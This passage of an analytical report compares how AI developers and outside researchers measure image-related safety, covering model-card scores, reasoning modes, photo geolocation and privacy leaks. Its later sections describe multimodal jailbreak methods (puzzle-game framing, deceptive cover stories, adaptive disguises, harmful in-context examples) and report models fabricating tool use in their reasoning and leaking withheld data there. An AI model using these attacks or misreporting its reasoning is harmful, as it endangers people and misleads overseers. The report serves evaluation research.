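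Google's main explanation is that it trained the new model to follow instructions more closely and refuse less. Such a model answers some harmless questions that its predecessor wrongly refused, and probably some harmful ones too. The card partly supports this, since the general release scored 33.5 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of how well a model follows instructions while remaining safe. But that result isn't specific to images, and greater willingness to answer doesn't explain why violations rose more on images than on text in both versions. The older model may have refused image prompts especially often, or the new one may be worse at noticing harm when part of it is in a picture.

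Google staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning safe answers the grader wrongly flagged, or "not egregious". The real violations were mostly replies to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative work such as historical fiction. This suggests that the model usually complied with a plain request rather than being tricked by a subtle combination of words and picture. Google doesn't say what share of the flagged answers were false positives or how it defines "egregious".

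False positives by themselves would not produce a rise. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the true shares of unsafe answers from the old and the new model. If the grader's catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* are the same for both, the earlier formula for OpenAI's grader gives a reported change of

(*u*₂ − *u*₁)(*s* − *f*)

The factor *s* − *f* is at most 1, so a grader that makes these mistakes makes the reported change smaller than the true one. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 5%, a reported rise of 12.9 points would mean a true rise of 17.2. False positives can account for the rise only if the grader wrongly flagged the new model's safe answers more often than the old one's. This is quite possible, because a short refusal is easy to recognise as safe, whereas a careful answer about a racist cartoon may repeat words that lead the grader to flag it as hate speech. Google's two explanations are therefore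 compatible, but the card contains no figures that could be used to test them.

Evaluators outside the development team also ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, using prompts they kept from the developers. They found Gemini 2.5 Flash about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash on the content policies. This is evidence against a large increase in serious violations, since the developers could not have tuned the model to those prompts. Google again gives no numbers and no separate result for images.

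The comparison may also have mixed two changes, a new model and the use of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash was Google's first model that let developers turn reasoning on or off. In the card's table of capability scores, Google labels the preview as thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash as non-thinking. The safety table has no such labels, so readers can't tell whether the preview was reasoning when it produced the extra violations.

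### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 Argon

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind's summary of the results said that it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on both safety and tone. The fall in text violations justifies much of that claim, but the summary is misleading about images, where violations rose by 3.1 points. Violations also rose by 0.2 points in the multilingual test. Google marked both increases as non-egregious.

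By then Google had replaced the line on following instructions with one on unjustified refusals of borderline prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's result was +3.7 points, so it refused more of these prompts than its predecessor, and it also broke the rules more often on images. An increase on this line is a regression, although the card describes the line as measuring the model's "ability to respond". Google marked the result as non-egregious, a label it attaches to regressions, and the Gemini 3.7 Flash card states that lower is better.

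A month later, Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures. Google DeepMind reports that its unjustified refusals fell by 10.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its image violations fell by 2.3 points. A model can therefore become more willing to answer without breaking the rules more often, which weakens the suggestion that Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations rose simply because it refused less. Fewer refusals could still explain the rise for images, because results for borderline prompts with pictures may differ from the rest, and Google publishes no separate refusal figure for them.

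Google DeepMind also ran its safety tests on Gemini 3 Pro in Deep Think, an optional mode for harder problems, and called the results consistent with those of the standard model. It gave no figures, so the results could differ by a tenth of a point or by two points. In the same model card, Google lists vulnerability to jailbreaks as one of the model's main risks. It considered Gemini 3 Pro less vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Pro but described jailbreaks as an open research problem.

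In more recent image results, Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no change from Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model Google based it on. Google DeepMind's list dates the two model cards 21 July and 13 August 2026, so the comparison covers about three weeks of development. The result is some reassurance that the update did no harm, but if Gemini 3.6 Flash had a high rate of violations, Gemini 3.7 Flash does too.

In October 2026 Google published a model card and a safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the card is 14 pages long and the report 217. He sums up the card's scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". Much of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals with dangerous capabilities. Its section on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control runs from page 13 to at least page 92.

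Zvi also complains that Google compared Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which made Argon look better. His clearest example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and he doesn't make this complaint about images. But a score reported only as a change from another model is especially open to this problem, because the developer chooses that model. If Google published a rate for every model, readers could choose their own comparison.

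### Anthropic's rule on faces

In 2024 Anthropic published the system prompts of its Claude apps, which are the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In them, Anthropic told Claude to act as if it could not recognise any face. Claude was allowed to describe someone's clothes or expression, but not to name them or mention anything it could know only by recognising them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the picture showed them.

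The ban on hints is needed because "the singer who won last year's contest" identifies someone almost as well as a name does. The ban on confirming a name is just as important, because without it a user with a photo of a stranger and a list of twenty employees could ask about each name in turn until the model confirmed one. A test that only checks whether the model's answer contains the right name would miss both kinds of violation.

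These instructions show how Anthropic wanted Claude to behave but don't measure how often it did so. They predate extended thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A model that writes out its reasoning could name the person there but not in its answer, so a test of the rule would have to specify whether the reasoning counts.

### What the developers disclose

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, organises its safety tests by the kind of danger. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has three categories: abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that can serve both good and harmful ends. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses malicious use and loss of control, and adds an assessment of dual-use capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Neither list has a category for image prompts. This arrangement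 makes sense for deciding how dangerous a model could be, but the name of a category doesn't tell a reader whether any of its prompts contained a picture.

OpenAI and Google each have a test specifically for image prompts. In the table below, Google's column covers the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful image requests | A rate for each category | Change from an earlier model, all policies combined |
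| Over-refusal on images | Part of the o3 test, but no score in the table | General score only; image score not found in the card |
| Jailbreaks with images | Not found in the vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card | Not found in the card |
| Identifying people | Rates for ordinary and adversarial prompts in the o3 card | Not found in the card |
| Locating photos | Not found in the vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card | Not found in the card |

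"Not found in the card" means only that the developer didn't publish a result there. Google may well test whether Gemini names strangers, but none of the six policies in its cards is about privacy. An answer that correctly gave a stranger's home address from a photo of their street might therefore not count as a violation in Google's image test.

Even the results in the first row can't be ranked. In November 2025 OpenAI's grader flagged 6.4% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's answers to self-harm images, and Google's grader had earlier flagged at least 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to image prompts. OpenAI's figure covers only one category, while Google's combines categories ranging from hate speech to bad medical advice. Google's reviewers said that many flagged answers were false positives, and OpenAI's grader may have a different false-positive rate. The two companies also use different prompts,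 and Google doesn't specify in its safety tables how much reasoning the models did or whether the product's filters were on.

The difficulty of the prompts can reverse the ranking of two models even if the graders make no mistakes. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 1% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones, and model B does so for 2% and 20%. If A's developer tests only plain requests, it will report an unsafe-answer rate of 1%. If B's developer uses equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, it will report 11%. B looks eleven times worse, but A would have had a rate of 15.5% on B's test.

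## Whether reasoning and image tools make answers safer

Differences in prompts and graders matter less when a tester runs the same prompts on one model with and without reasoning. Few published comparisons on closed models come close to that, and most of those use only text. Claude Fable 5.2 can't be tested this way because its reasoning can't be switched off.

### Instant and Thinking

OpenAI has released several ChatGPT models in pairs, with an Instant version for quick answers and a Thinking version that reasons at length. The table gives not_unsafe scores on image prompts for two of these pairs. The GPT-5.1 scores are from the November 2025 card, and the GPT-5.2 scores are from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a month later.

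| Category | 5.1 Instant | 5.1 Thinking | 5.2 Instant | 5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Extremism | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Illicit activity | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Attack planning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.941 |
| Erotic content | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

GPT-5.1 Thinking didn't beat Instant in any category. This is only weak evidence that Thinking was less safe, because if the two were equally safe, all five differences would still favour the same version about 6% of the time. In the next generation, Thinking did better than Instant in two categories and worse in two.

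The pairs are also a poor test of reasoning. OpenAI says GPT-5.1 Instant can decide when to think, but doesn't report how often it did so on the image prompts. The versions may also have been trained differently. On OpenAI's benchmark of difficult text requests, GPT-5.1 Instant beat Thinking on hate by 0.897 to 0.839, but GPT-5.2 Thinking beat Instant by 0.923 to 0.802. Because the lead reversed within a month, it probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained each version than with reasoning.

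The largest gap in both pairs is on self-harm, and the grader may have caused much of it. When OpenAI checked the failures by hand in December, it found that the grader had wrongly flagged some safe answers, and it promised to fix this. By July 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking's self-harm score had risen by 0.045 and GPT-5.1 Thinking's by slightly more, so OpenAI probably changed the test. This makes GPT-5.1's self-harm regression less certain than it looked in November.

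Reasoning seems to matter more for jailbreaks. In the text jailbreak test of the GPT-5.1 card, GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.974 and the August version of GPT-5 Instant only 0.683. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976 and GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.967, but on a harder version of the test, GPT-5.2 Instant scored only 0.878 and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.975. OpenAI attributed some of Instant's failures to grader errors. Reasoning may help more with jailbreaks because a model can recognise a blunt request at once but has to work out what a disguised one is asking for. If so, jailbreaks that include images would show the benefit of reasoning better than OpenAI's image test does, but neither card reports results for them.

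### Thinking on and off in the same model

Some closed models let users turn reasoning on or off. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both modes on 120 plain harmful requests and 96 jailbreaks, all text-only. The table shows the share of these prompts that drew harmful answers.

| Model | Plain requests, off | Plain requests, on | Jailbreaks, off | Jailbreaks, on |
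|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted jailbreaks much better but gave more harmful answers to plain requests. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance. On chemical and biological weapons and drugs, harmful answers rose from 2 out of 20 to 12 out of 20. The scoring may contribute to this, because it gives more weight to specific and convincing answers, and thinking may make the model's answers more detailed.

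Claude's scores with and without thinking differ in only two of the six categories, by one prompt each, and the totals correspond to 9 and 7 harmful answers. The FlagEval team nevertheless concluded that thinking made Claude safer in most categories. When the team varied the amount of reasoning GPT-5 used, its rate of harmful answers to plain requests stayed between 3.3% and 5.8%, with no clear trend.

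OpenAI ran a better-controlled test on an early reasoning model, o1-preview. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), 40 people attacked the model at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. This is good evidence that reasoning helps a closed model resist human attackers, though again only in text. Reasoning helped little against an automated attacker that could rewrite its request freely. That attacker often removed every sign of bad intent, leaving a question that OpenAI's policy might well allow the model to answer.

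In the same paper, Zaremba and colleagues also tested images, but not harmful requests. They showed a version of o1 pictures with small pixel changes designed to make a model misidentify the object. With more reasoning, the model labeled more of these pictures correctly, but it also labeled more of the unaltered pictures correctly, so it may just have become better at the task. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes a follow-up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low and high levels of thinking. Claude labeled the pictures from other models' descriptions, without seeing them, so the result is only weak evidence of how Claude itself handles images.

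In some experiments on open models, reasoning made image attacks more successful. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 69% for the open model R1-Onevision, compared with 62% when its reasoning was removed and 58% when it was shortened. One possible reason is that a model has to understand a harmful request before it can help with it. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of requests spread over several images, compared two open models with related reasoning models. The models that understood the prompts better were also easier to attack, and some of the others looked safe only because they had misread the request.

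*DeepSight* (2026), by contrast, found that reasoning models were safer on average than other models in tests with images, and about equally safe in text. But the models compared also differed in size and training. In text, results conflict even when experiments turn thinking on and off within a single model family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from the open model Qwen3 by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four sizes tested. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the middle-sized ones safer. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often with thinking on, in closed models as well as open ones. The attacks used on the closed models had already worked on open ones.

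### Fewer addresses from Claude

The clearest comparison of closed models on images with reasoning on and off concerns location. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked models for the addresses shown in DoxBench, their set of photos taken mainly in California. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking, allowing either one guess or three. The table gives the share of photos for which the model gave a checkable address (the verifiable response rate, or VRR) and the share it placed within 564 metres, the limit for "precise geolocation" in California's privacy law.

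| Model and guesses | VRR, off | VRR, on | Within 564 m, off | Within 564 m, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, one | 23.35% | 9.47% | 4.85% | 3.30% |
| Opus 4, one | 24.01% | 15.64% | 5.29% | 4.85% |
| Sonnet 4, three | 27.31% | 12.11% | 6.17% | 4.85% |
| Opus 4, three | 39.65% | 40.75% | 7.27% | 9.03% |

When the models were allowed one guess, thinking cut the number of addresses Sonnet gave by more than half and the number Opus gave by a third. The VRR counts only replies that contain a specific address in the requested format, so this drop does not show that the models refused more often. A reply that declines to help a stalker counts the same as one that names only the neighbourhood or says there are too few clues.

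The accuracy figures suggest that thinking mostly removed bad guesses. The percentages in the table all fit counts out of 454 photos. If those counts are right, Sonnet gave 106 addresses without thinking, 22 of them within 564 metres, and 43 with thinking, 15 of them within that distance. If thinking had made it refuse regardless of how well it could place the photo, only about 9 of the 43 would have been that close. Opus gave 109 addresses without thinking and 71 with it, but the number within 564 metres fell only from 24 to 22. Thinking may also have improved some of the remaining guesses. Either way, a stalker would have lost far fewer useful addresses than the fall in VRR suggests.

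The three-guess results for Opus are also better explained by uncertainty about the address than by refusal to give it. With thinking on, Opus's VRR rose from 16% to 41% when Luo and colleagues allowed three guesses. Extra guesses would help a model that couldn't decide between several streets, but they shouldn't make a model that objects to revealing someone's home more willing to do so. Sonnet with thinking still gave few addresses when allowed three guesses, so it may have refused more often, but checking this would require reading its replies.

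Another result from Luo and colleagues shows that the original reluctance was weak. They took the photos for which the models without extended thinking had given no address and told the models to reason about the visual clues first. With one guess allowed, Opus gave an address for 94% of these photos and Sonnet for 85%, though fewer than 4% were within 564 metres. So the models gave fewer addresses when they reasoned in Anthropic's own thinking mode, but many more when they were prompted to reason. The *FlagEval Findings Report* says thinking led Gemini 2.5 Flash to give more correct locations in a test with 44 photos.

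### A harmless task with an image tool

Tools that crop or mark up an image could affect safety separately from reasoning in words. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open models with 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that pairs harmful questions with images. In one condition, the model got the harmful question and its image straight away. In the other, it first solved a harmless visual task by sending a request to an image tool and receiving a processed picture, and only then got the harmful question. The tool therefore never processed the image paired with the harmful question, whereas in ChatGPT the model crops and enlarges the user's picture. The judge saw only the final answer.

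The table's two text columns are controls in which the earlier turn contained only text, on either an ordinary or a harmful topic. All figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Direct | After ordinary text | After harmful text | After image tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 33.2% | 36.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 39.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 38.1% | 35.6% | 23.8% |
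| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 44.1% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 43.1% | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 51.0% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

On Qwen3-VL-235B, the tool task reduced successful attacks from 73 to 48 out of 202. The relative reduction ranged from 17% for Llama-4-Scout to 52% for Gemma-3-12B. Text-only turns had little effect on most models, so earlier conversation alone doesn't explain the reduction.

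Tian and colleagues then tested whether the picture returned by the tool made the difference, by swapping it and keeping the rest of the exchange. On Qwen3-VL-235B, attack success was 26.2% with an unsafe-looking picture, 24.8% with a harmless one and 25.7% with a blank or noisy one, all far below the direct rate. They concluded that calling the tool matters more than the picture it returns.

They also tried putting a generated picture before the question without any tool. On Qwen3-VL-235B this gave 38.1% with a neutral picture and 35.6% with a harmful one, the same two figures as for the text-only turns, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the paper reports one set of results twice, one of these controls is missing for its main model. The text-only results for the other six models would be unaffected.

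Each figure in the table comes from a single run with one judge. When Tian and colleagues repeated the tool condition five times on Qwen3-VL-8B, attack success ranged from 17.3% to 24.8%. Even the highest rate was well below the direct rate of 34.2%, so this variation can't explain the main effect. However, it is larger than the differences between the swapped pictures.

I am less sure that the effect reflects better judgment about harm. A third of the 202 questions are about legal opinions, financial advice, health or government decisions, where the results depend heavily on what the judge considers harmful. Tian and colleagues also didn't score harmless questions after the tool task, so attack success could have fallen because the models became vaguer or more likely to refuse everything.

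### The proposed explanation inside the model

To explain the effect, Tian and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the hidden states that went with safe answers and subtracted the average for unsafe ones. The result is a direction *u*, and the safety score of a hidden state *h* is

*S* = *u* · *h*

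If using the tool adds a shift *v* to the hidden state, the score changes by *u* · *v*. When this change is positive, some prompts that would have drawn an unsafe answer cross the threshold and draw a safe one. Prompts far below the threshold still draw unsafe answers, which would explain why the tool task stops only some attacks.

Two findings support this account. The score separated safe from unsafe answers better after the tool task, when a random safe answer outscored a random unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 85% with direct questions. The direction also hardly changed when the researchers swapped the returned picture.

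They then altered the model's hidden states as it answered. Adding the safety direction found with direct questions lowered attack success on direct questions from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as the tool task had. Subtracting it after the tool task raised attack success from 24.8% to 31.7%. These results show that the direction influences whether the model gives an unsafe answer, but not that the tool task lowers attack success by shifting hidden states in that direction, because pushing a model towards safe answers should reduce successful attacks whatever the tool does.

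A more direct test would add *v*, the average shift that the tool task produces, to a model that hasn't used the tool. Tian and colleagues didn't run this test. Their closest experiment added the safety direction measured after the tool task, which only lowered attack success from 36.6% to 34.5%. They describe their evidence as partial, which seems right.

It is unknown whether closed models react the same way. OpenAI trained o3 and its successors to use image tools during their reasoning, so a tool call may affect them differently from the open models. Using the tool on the harmful image itself could make answers safer or less safe, since enlarging small print might help a model notice a forbidden request or help it carry one out. OpenAI's image scores don't separate answers that involved a tool from the rest. Outside researchers could repeat the tool task on closed models through an API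 that supports image tools, but they couldn't examine the models' hidden states.

### What visible reasoning gives away

A model's reasoning can reveal content that its final answer withholds, and developers differ in how much of that reasoning they show users. *ReasoningShield* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 and 4 return their full reasoning in a separate field, but the FlagEval team lists Gemini as showing only summaries. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) left GPT-5.4 out of its test of models' reasoning because it had no reasoning from that model to examine.

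The FlagEval team also checked whether visible reasoning contained harmful material even when the answer was safe. On its plain harmful requests, it found this in 4.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.9% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and none for Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 120 prompts, so these rates represent roughly five, two, one and zero cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's true rate could still be as high as 3%. The rate for Mistral's Magistral Medium was 49.6%.

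Private information seems to leak through reasoning more often. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* covers 4,000 replies from four models working with tools and private data. In 743 replies, the answer withheld the sensitive information, but the reasoning revealed it in 440 of those. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that switching thinking on in Qwen3 8B lowered the share of answers that leaked protected records from 55% to 42%. But with thinking on, 65% of replies exposed records when the reasoning was counted too, so checking only the answers would have made thinking look like an improvement.

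Telling a model to keep sensitive details out of its reasoning doesn't reliably work. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models instructed to replace those details with placeholders still used at least one real detail in their reasoning 19% to 78% of the time.

All these measurements use text. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) presents a monitor for reasoning about images. That reasoning can contain biased guesses about a person even when the answer is harmless. None of these works measures how often a closed model's reasoning summary includes a name or address from a photo when the answer leaves it out. In the system cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI defines not_unsafe by the model's output and doesn't specify whether that includes the reasoning summary.

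Models can also make up what they write about an image. The FlagEval team found Gemini models claiming in their reasoning to have run reverse image searches when the search feature was off. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and checked whether its models would answer anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 54% of the time, and 89% when instructed to use a strict format. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered about 34% of the time with or without that instruction.

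## Jailbreak experiments with images by outside researchers

The developers' scores for forbidden image requests mostly reflect how models respond when someone asks openly. Outside researchers also test disguised requests. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these with images on closed reasoning models, and their attacks succeeded on 31% to 98% of requests.

In *GAMBIT*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned harmful requests into a game. The model received a picture cut into shuffled tiles and was told that it was losing a quiz and had to solve the puzzle to catch up. If it refused, a second model rewrote the prompt. The requests came from HADES, a public set of 750 harmful instructions with matching images.

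In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) used one model to attack another in conversation. The attacking model's messages keep to a respectable cover story, such as writing a report for the police, for several turns while requesting more detail about the target model's replies. The team paired each of 100 harmful tasks from the AdvBench benchmark with a harmless picture from the internet.

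In *PolyJailbreak*, a separate team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built a program that learns which disguises work on a given model. It combines changes to the text and picture with styles of persuasion, and adjusts the mix after each failure. The team ran it on 400 harmful instructions in eight categories, from harassment to weapons.

In September 2026, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues tested the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. Their prompts contained examples of a model answering harmful requests, followed by the request the team wanted answered. The prompts also included pictures with small pixel changes designed to encourage a harmful answer. Calculating these changes requires access to a model's internal workings, so the team used the open model MiniGPT-4 to make them, then sent the pictures to the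 two closed models.

| Attack | Target | Requests | Attempts per request | Best comparison | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMBIT | o4-mini | 750 | 5 | 11.73% | 31.33% |
| GAMBIT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 750 | 5 | 66.00% | 92.13% |
| Intention deception | GPT-5 | 100 | Several turns, with retries | 0% | 84% |
| Intention deception | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | Several turns, with retries | 0% | 65% |
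| PolyJailbreak | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 | Up to 15 | 96.50% | 97.25% |
| PolyJailbreak | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 400 | Up to 15 | 46.00% | 34.50% |
| Perturbed examples | GPT-5.4 | 13 categories | 1, averaged over 5 runs | 15.79% | 44.45% |
| Perturbed examples | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 categories | 1, averaged over 5 runs | 19.68% | 47.09% |

For the first three attacks, "best comparison" is the strongest rival attack in the same paper. For the perturbed-examples attack, which uses eight examples, it is the success rate with an altered request but no examples.

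These rates can't be used to rank the models, because each study used its own attack, requests and judge. MMJailBench and OmniSafeBench-MM, by contrast, tested many models on the same image prompts. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on more than 90% of requests in three of the studies, including 98% with intention deception, so its weakness is unlikely to be due to one team's setup. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra.

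### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Over PolyJailbreak's 15 attempts, an independent chance of 2.8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 34.5% success rate reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others. If one request in five works every time and the other four never do, the average chance of success per attempt is 20%, but making five attempts at each request still succeeds on only 20% of requests. Attackers also learn from failure. GAMBIT and PolyJailbreak change the prompt after a refusal, so a later attempt may be better than the first.

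Hu and colleagues measured the combined effect on GPT-4o. On self-harm requests, the initial attempt worked 64.67% of the time. Five rounds of rewriting raised this to 88%, and twenty rounds to 94%. If each attempt had independently worked at the initial rate, more than 99% of requests would have succeeded within five attempts. The requests that fail at first are evidently harder to get past the model, and rewriting the prompt doesn't fully make up for that.

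The paper doesn't report the same test for o4-mini. The attack succeeded against o4-mini on 31.33% of requests within five attempts. If those requests work every time, a single attempt would also succeed on 31.33%. If each works only once in five tries, a single attempt would succeed on about 6%. The paper also describes the five-attempt budget in two ways, as five runs of the attack and as a limit of five rewrites. If each run allowed five rewrites, o4-mini may have received 25 or more prompts per request.

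How many tries the attacker gets is even less clear for intention deception. The attacker can retry the same prompt and follow up on several points from the conversation in separate branches. One harmful answer anywhere counts as a success. The main text doesn't give the number of turns, branches or retries, so GPT-5 could have an attack success rate (ASR) of 84% even if only a small share of its replies were harmful.

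### What the judges counted as harmful

All four studies used AI models to judge the answers. GAMBIT used Llama Guard 3, an open model that labels answers safe or unsafe, and Hu and colleagues list their reliance on a single automatic judge as a limitation. An answer labeled "unsafe" also might not work if someone followed it.

For PolyJailbreak, DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers during the attack, and GPT-4o rated how harmful they were from 1 (no harm) to 5. Claude's answers averaged 3.18. This average seems to cover all 400 requests, since even attacks that never succeeded have average scores, close to 1. If so, the failed attacks on Claude must have averaged at least 2.2, even if every successful one scored 5. GPT-4o therefore rated many answers that counted as failures as somewhat harmful, and a stricter definition of a safe answer would have given Claude an ASR above 34.5%.

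The definition of success matters most in the intention-deception study. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", which means giving as much help as it safely can instead of just refusing. Wang and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of success. GPT-5 answered the harmful question directly in 23% of tasks. In another 61%, it didn't answer directly but offered an alternative that the judge considered harmful, which the team calls para-jailbreaking. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 34% and 31%. GPT-5 looks clearly worse than Claude if both kinds count, but slightly better if only direct answers do.

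The example on the paper's first page shows how hard such alternatives are to judge. GPT-5 declined to give procedural steps for handling biological material and instead listed equipment, including freezers, centrifuges and sterilisers. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a detailed, step-by-step procedure. The printed excerpt looks less serious than that, since ordinary biology laboratories have this equipment, though the full answer may contain worse. Para-jailbreaking is possible, because a model can refuse a question and still give away the useful part of the answer, but the 61% figure doesn't measure how many answers would have helped an attacker.

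Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and a benchmark with 13 kinds of prohibited request, including malware and fraud but also legal, financial and health advice. An answer from GPT-5.4 to an investment question can therefore count as a success, just as working malware can. This may explain part of the 15.79% success rate against GPT-5.4 without any harmful examples. OpenAI's image test has no category for such advice.

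### More examples, more harmful answers

The number of harmful examples strongly affected the results for both newer models. These are the success rates with altered pictures:

| Model | No examples | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.79% | 33.64% | 44.45% | 52.23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.68% | 39.34% | 47.09% | 55.51% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating the model as though it had a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each example acts as evidence about which mode the conversation calls for. Let λ be the initial probability of the harmful mode and α the average evidence from one harmful example. After *k* examples, the probability *P* of the harmful mode satisfies

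log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = log(λ/(1 − λ)) + *k*α

In the simplest case, the harmful mode always gives a harmful answer and the safe mode never does. *P* is then the ASR, and every four examples should raise the left side by the same amount. For GPT-5.4, the successive rises are 0.99, 0.46 and 0.31, so later examples add less than the first ones. This is compatible with the theory, because examples may repeat one another and neither mode has to be perfectly consistent. A fitted version that also includes the strength and variety of the examples had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points on results it hadn't been fitted to.

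Two modes describe the data well, but the evidence that closed models really have them is weaker. The team looked for the modes directly only in the hidden states of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

Harmless examples had the opposite effect. When only two of the eight examples were harmful, the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 fell to 16.57%, about the same as with none. A developer could in principle add harmless examples to every prompt, but this also lowered open models' scores on ordinary tasks.

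Placing harmful exchanges before a request doesn't always help an attacker. Wang and colleagues tried this with text requests to the open model LLaVA while preparing PolyJailbreak. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 38.75%, perhaps because the earlier exchanges made the attacker's purpose obvious.

### What the image adds

Three of the studies also included text-only versions of their attacks. For the perturbed examples, the table compares altered text alone with altered text plus altered images.

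| Attack | Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention deception | GPT-5 | 63% | 84% |
| Intention deception | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 65% |
| PolyJailbreak | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.50% | 97.25% |
| PolyJailbreak | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.25% | 34.50% |
| Perturbed examples | GPT-5.4 | 35.69% | 48.41% |
| Perturbed examples | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 40.12% | 50.24% |

The image version did better in every row, but the reasons are less certain. In the intention-deception study, Wang and colleagues conclude that images increase the number of harmful answers. The 21-point rise on GPT-5 is too large to be chance if the attack is otherwise the same, but with 100 tasks, the 6-point rise on Claude could easily be chance. Changing the attacking model also had effects of similar size. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced Qwen-Plus as the attacker, text-only success rose from 63% to 79% on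 GPT-5 and fell from 59% to 36% on Claude. The team ran the image version only with Qwen-Plus, so images might help less with another attacker, or not at all.

PolyJailbreak reports the largest differences between disguising the text and adding a crafted picture together and doing either alone. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguising only the text gave an attack success rate of 25.5%, and adding a crafted picture to the plain request gave 25%. If the two methods worked independently, combining them would succeed about 44% of the time, but it succeeded 97.25% of the time. The test design may explain part of this gap. If the program wrote the text to go with a picture, removing the picture would leave an incomplete attack.

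FlipAttack, a text-only method that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison, had a success rate of 96.5% on Gemini and 46% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pictures were essential to PolyJailbreak's success on Gemini, but FlipAttack did about as well there without them, and it did better than PolyJailbreak on Claude. The best of the older image attacks reached only 10% on Gemini and 0.5% on Claude.

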